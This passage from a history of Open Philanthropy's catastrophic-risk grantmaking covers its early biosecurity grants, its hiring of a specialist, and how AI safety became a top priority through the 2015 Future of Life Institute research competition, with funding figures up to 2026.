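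The panel's staff told Open Philanthropy that some politicians would do more about biosecurity if they had help designing policies and drafting laws. Attention to it had faded since the early 2000s, and turnover in Congress had left fewer members who made it a priority. Open Philanthropy thought the grant had a reasonable chance of improving policy. Even if policy didn't improve quickly, the panel might set priorities and build a network for later efforts.

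The grant also let Open Philanthropy see how a large group of experts ranked biosecurity policies, since it did not think its own staff knew enough to rank them. The meetings brought together many of the people it needed to know.

Open Philanthropy listed several risks with the grant. A similar report in 2011, from the Bipartisan WMD Terrorism Research Center, seemed to have changed little. The panel's staff thought theirs would do better because it would take a more cooperative tone and propose better policies. The panel also focused on protecting the United States, including from weapons that could not cause a pandemic, whereas Open Philanthropy cared most about global catastrophes. The staff had strong policy credentials but perhaps less experience with outreach. The panel had initially appealed to Open Philanthropy partly because its director, Robert Kadlec, came recommended, but he left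 for a job with the Senate intelligence committee after Open Philanthropy had decided on the grant.

That list omits the risk posed by industry ties. All of the panel's early funding came from the biodefence industry, and one panelist was the chief executive of the Biotechnology Industry Organization. Companies that sell biodefence products stand to gain if the government takes biodefence more seriously. Open Philanthropy mentioned the industry money only as a sign that the panel had few other sources of funding. Its own grant made the panel less dependent on that money, which is arguably another point in the grant's favour.

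The panel published its report in 2015, with 33 recommendations. Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $1.3 million in August 2016 and added $500,000 in February 2017. By the time of the renewal, the House version of the annual defence bill and a separate Senate bill both contained language that matched two of the panel's three main recommendations: a White House council to coordinate biodefence and a national biodefence strategy. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that Congress might have introduced something similar anyway, but thought it reasonable to credit the panel because the bills followed its specific proposals.

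Jaime Yassif, who investigated the renewal, assessed the panel's influence using materials its staff provided. Those materials are weak evidence, since a group applying for $1.3 million has a strong incentive to present its record well. The wording of the bills is better evidence, because anyone can compare it with the report. Lempel was more enthusiastic in 2017, when he called the initial signs "incredibly successful" and pointed to a meeting with Vice President Joe Biden and several congressional hearings, though he said he had not been there for all of the follow-up.

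The White House released a National Biodefense Strategy in September 2018. The panel, which by 2020 had become the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, describes the strategy as a top recommendation of its 2015 report. It also says the White House based its September 2021 pandemic preparedness plan on one of the commission's later reports. The bills from 2016 make the claim about the 2018 strategy fairly credible. But publishing a strategy is an early step towards being prepared, and this one was little more than a year old when COVID-19 appeared.

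The commission became one of the program's longest-running grantees. Open Philanthropy recommended about $2.6 million over two years in 2018. It made two grants totalling $2.97 million in 2020, according to Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense*, followed by $1.35 million in 2021, $5.2 million in 2022 and $4.6 million in 2025. Including the earlier grants, the total is about $18.8 million, more than 60 times the original $300,000. At least two later grant investigators evidently thought the work was worth continuing.

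### Safety at a student competition

In May 2016, Open Philanthropy granted iGEM, the student competition in synthetic biology, $520,000 over three years. Synthetic biologists redesign living things for useful purposes, and Lempel expected some of the competitors to become leaders of the field. iGEM could spend the money on any safety and security work. It planned to use $70,000 for a pilot workshop and $450,000 for three years' salary for a new full-time employee, who would check projects before students began working with potentially dangerous materials and advise teams if concerns came up later.

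Open Philanthropy had three reasons for the grant. Some of the students might be handling dangerous materials, so safety at the competition mattered in itself. Their projects could also show what was becoming possible in synthetic biology and where safety rules had gaps. And iGEM could serve as a testing ground, for instance for a government considering a new regulation. Lempel hoped these tests would show how to build a culture of safety among amateur biologists more generally. Gronvall had suggested in the 2014 call that foundations could educate that community.

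Lempel had been in regular contact with iGEM's safety advisers for about a year before the grant. One of them, Kenneth Oye, estimated that the new post would cost $150,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's main doubt was that the competition might take up most of the new employee's time, leaving little for work that would help the wider field. This was serious because two of the three reasons for the grant were about the wider field. Open Philanthropy planned to talk with iGEM about every six months and perhaps do a fuller evaluation near the end. When Wiblin asked in August 2017 whether the grant had worked, Lempel said it was too early to tell.

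### Finding a specialist

The two grants came to $820,000, a small sum for the program's top priority. Open Philanthropy limited its early grants because it wanted a specialist to set the strategy. A funder in this field had to understand how its money would interact with billions of dollars of public spending, and to weigh protection from the next flu pandemic against protection from technologies that did not exist yet. It could also fund almost any kind of organisation, from local projects to intergovernmental bodies. Lempel had spent a year to a year and a half learning about the subject and still called himself a novice.

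The search lasted more than a year, partly because a large AI grant took time away from it. Open Philanthropy called the search long-running when it announced that Yassif had joined.

Yassif had a doctorate in biophysics and a master's degree in science and security, training that Lempel lacked. She had also worked for the government, which dominated the field's funding. At the Department of Defense, she focused on oversight of the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, which works to secure dangerous weapons and materials abroad. At the Department of Health and Human Services, she worked on the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to improve countries' defences against epidemics.

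In January 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $16 million over three years for the Center for Health Security, which had moved to Johns Hopkins University. This was almost 20 times the first two grants combined. Open Philanthropy expected the center's annual budget to rise from $5.3 million to about $8 million, and hoped the center's leaders would spend less time raising money and give the government more candid advice.

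Yassif left in 2019 for NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. By then she had recommended and managed $40 million in grants, according to NTI's *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*. The money paid for new biosecurity programs at think tanks, leadership training, new work in China and India, and the Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' readiness for epidemics. NTI says these grants "rebuilt the field", but this is generous praise from her employer, in an announcement of her promotion. Her grants totaled almost 50 times as much as the two early grants. Recruiting was part of Lempel's job, but he said only that "we made our hire", so it is unclear how much credit he should get for hiring her.

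Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led the 2019 study of natural extinction rates, later took over as head of the program. By 2025 its priorities included protective equipment, early detection of outbreaks, medical countermeasures and how AI might add to biological risks. It also still funded policy work and training. Recent awards listed in Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* include $6.53 million for the Council on Strategic Risks, partly for fellowships and policy, and $4 million for SecureBio. The team was hiring again in 2025, and this time most of the jobs did not require a background in biology.

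## How did AI risk become a top priority?

Berger ranked AI third in June 2014, though he was not confident that it belonged there. By 2016 the organisation's staff were spending more time on it than on any other catastrophic risk. They had changed their minds largely because of a conference in Puerto Rico and a research competition that followed it.

### The disagreement in 2014

Berger thought that machines might outperform people in nearly all intellectual work within decades. He listed several possible dangers, including accidents, crime and "extremely powerful autonomous agents", but he thought only the last could cause a global catastrophe. As far as he could tell, most academic AI researchers did not consider it a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them.

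He hesitated because he had not seen credible AI researchers publish a rigorous assessment that supported their lack of concern. Some people, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, also thought there was already important work to do, as did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems safe. Berger suggested that a funder could pay for such an assessment, which would be useful even if it showed that the majority was right. If AI did become a priority, he expected it to get less money than biosecurity or geoengineering.

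Karnofsky added a note to Berger's post saying that he found the cause more promising, "to a fairly substantial degree". He agreed that most experts seemed to think little useful preparation could be done, but he thought the stakes were large enough to justify the work even if it was unlikely to help. He also wanted to know why so little was happening. Researchers might have had good reasons to think that nothing needed doing yet, but he guessed that they had failed to act even though action could help.

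The two men mostly disagreed about how much the experts' lack of concern counted as evidence. Berger was right to defer to researchers if they had studied the arguments and rejected them, but their opinion was much weaker evidence if most of them had never engaged with the arguments. Karnofsky's point about the stakes can't settle this alone, because without some reason to think the probability isn't tiny, it would justify work on any sufficiently terrible danger. Both men needed to know what the experts thought.

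### The Puerto Rico conference

The staff set out to ask mainstream computer scientists what they thought of the arguments in *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people. When the staff learned that the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with extreme risks from powerful technologies, was planning a conference on the subject, they paused their own investigation, apart from keeping up with major new writing and the critical responses to it. In January 2015, Lempel went to the conference in Puerto Rico with Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who advised Open Philanthropy.

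Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". The staff took the open letter that came out of it as fairly clear evidence that many people with relevant expertise saw real risks in AI and thought useful research could begin. By March they considered the cause highly important, though still unsure about the details of some key people's views.

The letter answered only part of Berger's objection. It showed that serious researchers were willing to be publicly associated with the subject, but Berger had asked for a rigorous assessment of one particular danger, which a letter could not provide. The letter called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which someone worried only about accidents in ordinary software could support. The organisers wanted such research to happen, so their guests were probably not a fair sample of the field.

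Soon after the conference, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, about as much as Berger had found was spent worldwide each year on solar geoengineering research. The gift helped the field but also made it less neglected, which mattered because the program looked for neglected causes. In March, Open Philanthropy could not tell how crowded the field had become or what would be left to fund. It decided to stay in close touch with the institute and watch for gaps.

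### The research competition

The institute issued a request for proposals, an open competition for grants. It planned to give out about $6 million of Musk's money for research projects and new centres on policy and forecasting. Open Philanthropy saw this as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. It wanted the competition to go well, partly because good researchers might lose interest in the subject if the institute turned them down.

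Lempel was the main contact with the institute. He reviewed the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. They and their colleagues concluded that $6 million would leave several promising proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute that it planned to recommend at least $1 million.

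The prospect of a grant gave Open Philanthropy a say in how the competition was run, which was a major reason it considered making one. Amodei joined the review panel. Lempel helped with logistics and asked the institute to change how it communicated with applicants and the public. He believed it made most of the changes he requested.

In late June, Open Philanthropy representatives attended the meeting that decided the awards. They settled on $1,186,000, enough to cover all the proposals the panel considered strongest. Tegmark (2015) announced on the institute's behalf in *And the winners are…* that 37 teams, from almost 300 applicants, would share about $7 million over three years. Their subjects included how AI systems could learn what people want by watching them, how those systems could explain their decisions, and how people could keep control of autonomous weapons.

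### Why short projects left money unused

Musk's gift came with a rule that the institute had to spend the $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Applicants could propose projects of one, two or three years, and generally asked for the same amount each year. Suppose the panel had chosen three-year projects costing $1.4 million a year and one-year projects costing $600,000:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
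|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year projects | $1.4m | $1.4m | $1.4m | $4.2m |
| One-year projects | $0.6m | $0 | $0 | $0.6m |
| Left unused | $0 | $0.6m | $0.6m | $1.2m |

The panel could not put the unused $1.2 million into more three-year projects, because it had no money left for their first year. But if the one-year teams took their $600,000 over three years, at $200,000 a year, that would free $400,000 in the first year. The panel could then add three-year projects costing $400,000 a year and spend the whole $6 million.

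Lempel helped rework budgets in this way, and many of the teams that Open Philanthropy asked to spread their funding agreed. The rule did not apply to Open Philanthropy's own money, so the organization could also pay for short projects directly. It later judged that about ten projects would probably have lost some value without Lempel's work on their budgets.

### The applicants' complaints

Lempel also passed on what applicants were telling Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The grants allowed no more than 15% for overheads, the share a university takes for its general costs, and some applicants did not know whether or when to negotiate this with their institutions. Others were concerned about who was on the review panel.

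Small grants caused a more serious problem. The institute had decided to make smaller grants so that it could fund more projects, and it told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. The application was long for a grant of that size, and several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed, but some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were partly to blame, and that the withdrawals might help explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning. This gap mattered because deep learning is the technique behind today's leading AI systems.

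The competition also gave Lempel's team a clear example of a problem he later described to Wiblin, that people who want a foundation's money may not be candid with it. The institute was helping to choose the research while also raising money for it. Before the second round, it gave Open Philanthropy an estimate, based on a poll of its reviewers, of how many proposals were high quality. Open Philanthropy read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. It could check the estimate only because the institute had shared every proposal. Open Philanthropy also made mistakes, and blamed itself for a misunderstanding over the public announcement.

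### What the grant achieved

Open Philanthropy reviewed the results a year and a half into the projects. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* relies heavily on the judgement of Lempel and Daniel Dewey. Dewey had helped the institute run the competition and had since become Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI. Both were therefore assessing their own work, and the institute's staff read the review before publication.

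Amodei had argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round, and 10 advanced. Four of those won grants and the panel rejected four. The other two either failed or withdrew, and Open Philanthropy's notes did not show which. The staff believed none of the 10 would have advanced without Amodei, and took the four grants as a sign that his advice was good. The grants are weak evidence of that, because Amodei was on the review panel and could presumably speak up for proposals he liked.

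About eight of the 37 funded projects had been below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Dividing $1,186,000 by eight gives about $148,000 for each added project. That is close to what many projects cost, since Open Philanthropy put a typical budget at around $60,000 a year, often for three years. Staff were surprised that this was less than they would expect to pay for one graduate student.

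The figure of $148,000 is still very rough. Without the grant, the institute might have funded some of the eight projects anyway by cutting other teams' budgets. If it would have funded four that way, the cost per added project would double to nearly $300,000, although without the grant the other teams would also have had less to spend. Reworking the budgets freed some of Musk's money too, so Open Philanthropy did not pay for all the additional research. The calculation also leaves out staff time.

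Dewey thought that four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably would not have happened without the competition. Nobody had studied these 13 projects, about a third of the total, in depth. Six grants went to policy and strategy projects that Open Philanthropy probably would not have wanted to fund. Eight went to people or groups in the effective altruism community who were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway.

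The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy thought its effect on those totals was probably small, since the competition would have gone ahead without it. It hoped the competition had made safety research more respectable. The best evidence was that the National Science Foundation, an American government funder, had adopted some similar language in a call for proposals at Russell's urging. But an official there had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Open Philanthropy did not know whether the competition had played any role.

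The staff had also become somewhat more worried about relabelled research, in which academics describe work they would have done anyway as AI safety. Any funder that invites established researchers into a new field faces this problem, because the easiest way to write a proposal is to add a new introduction to an existing project. Open Philanthropy did not say how many of the 37 teams it suspected of this. Possible relabelling makes the count of papers hard to interpret, since a relabelled project can produce as many papers as a new one.

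Lempel believed the results of taking part were worth the money, but he was less confident that they were worth the substantial time he had spent. His doubt is more persuasive than his approval because a grantmaker has little reason to play down the value of his own work. Time was also scarcer than money, since the donors had billions to give away and only a handful of people could investigate anything.

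### The change of priorities and its cost

In September 2015, Karnofsky raised AI to a top priority alongside biosecurity. He wrote in the update on GiveWell's blog that the competition had convinced the staff that AI research needed more money than Musk had provided. Interest in the field and the number of projects were both growing quickly. In March the staff had thought the field too small to keep a specialist busy, but now they thought it might need one.

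The competition was decent evidence of a funding gap, though a fairly small one. Among nearly 300 applications, Open Philanthropy found about $1.2 million of extra work it wanted to fund. The low budgets probably hid some demand. Even so, the lack of strong proposals seems to have been at least as much of a problem as the lack of money, and a funder can't fix that just by giving more money. It would have to help more researchers enter the field. That need is a better argument for a full-time specialist than the unfunded proposals were.

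There was little published analysis behind the change. *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, published by Open Philanthropy, describes the organisation's 2015 report on AI as a shallow investigation and a first brief look at the area. Staff had learned much more from months of reading proposals and talking to researchers, but outsiders could not check most of it because Open Philanthropy could not publish the rejected applications and did not release notes of its conversations.

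Karnofsky admitted that the grant had slowed the search for a biosecurity specialist, which had been the program's top priority. He thought the staff could have spent less time investigating the grant, still recommended it, and made more progress on the search. He did not say how long it had delayed the search. Yassif recommended and managed $40 million of grants in roughly three years, or a little over $1 million a month. If the AI work delayed her arrival by three months, it also delayed more than $3 million of biosecurity grants, nearly three times the size of the AI grant, and any work that depended on them.

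The competition brought Lempel and Dewey together. In September 2015, Karnofsky wrote that a contractor who might become a program officer had begun a deeper investigation of the AI field. He did not name the contractor, but his later review makes clear that it was Dewey. In 2017 Open Philanthropy mentioned the relationship between Dewey and Lempel only as a possible benefit of the grant, and with little confidence. If working together led to Dewey's hiring, that may have mattered more than any of the eight added projects.

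### The AI program from 2016

By the time Karnofsky set out the plans for 2016, he believed that AI stood out "unusually strongly" on importance, neglectedness and tractability. He and Beckstead were to work on it alongside Dewey, because he thought one specialist would not be enough in the first year. Karnofsky expected this to leave the organisation with much less capacity for choosing new causes, and this time he accepted that in advance. He did not promise much grantmaking, since the main aim was to prepare for more later.

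The program recommended about $11 million of AI grants in 2016. Karnofsky listed $5.56 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, $2.4 million for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, about $2 million for the Future of Humanity Institute and $500,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Much of the money was meant to give academics more places to work on technical safety. Karnofsky did not think he could point to any tangible impact yet.

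Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, divided the subject into misalignment risks, about whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, and strategic risks, about how powerful actors will respond to advanced AI. He later left the post. Open Philanthropy's *Daniel Dewey AI Alignment Projects 2022* (2022) records a $175,000 grant for his work on alignment.

Berger's doubts continued long after the 2014 ranking. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he wrote that he initially doubted that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. For several years he half expected AI progress to slow down, but it did not. By September 2026 he was calling the early bets "quite prescient", in an interview reported in Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Rapid progress supports the decision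 to work on AI early, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the organisation chose the right grants.

In 2016 biosecurity received about twice as much as AI. The position has since reversed, according to figures in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*:

| Year | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about $11 million | just over $21 million |
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
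| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | over $150 million by September |

The recent AI figures cover technical safety, security and field-building. The 2016 biosecurity figure includes the $16 million for the Center for Health Security, which Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2017.

Technical safety research alone received $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. Berger partly credited a request for proposals, the kind of competition the Future of Life Institute had run ten years earlier. He thought the field now had useful lines of research to pursue and was short mainly of money and talent.

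Individual grants have grown even faster. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is about 135 times the $1,186,000 Open Philanthropy granted in 2015. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs, and that the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had followed the institute's competition for several months before settling on an amount.

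In October 2025, the program changed its name from Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence to Navigating Transformative AI. Some people had taken the old name as a sign of general opposition to the technology, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025). Most of the money still goes towards preventing catastrophes, but the program is also open to work on securing AI's benefits. It supports technical research, policy work and training for people entering the field. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* also lists projects that would matter most if AI transforms the world soon.

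The program now also tries to create new organisations through *Project Tailwind*, which invites founders to start AI safety institutions and offers a bounty for successful referrals. Coefficient Giving is also hiring more grantmakers because it considers staff time the main limit on what it can achieve.
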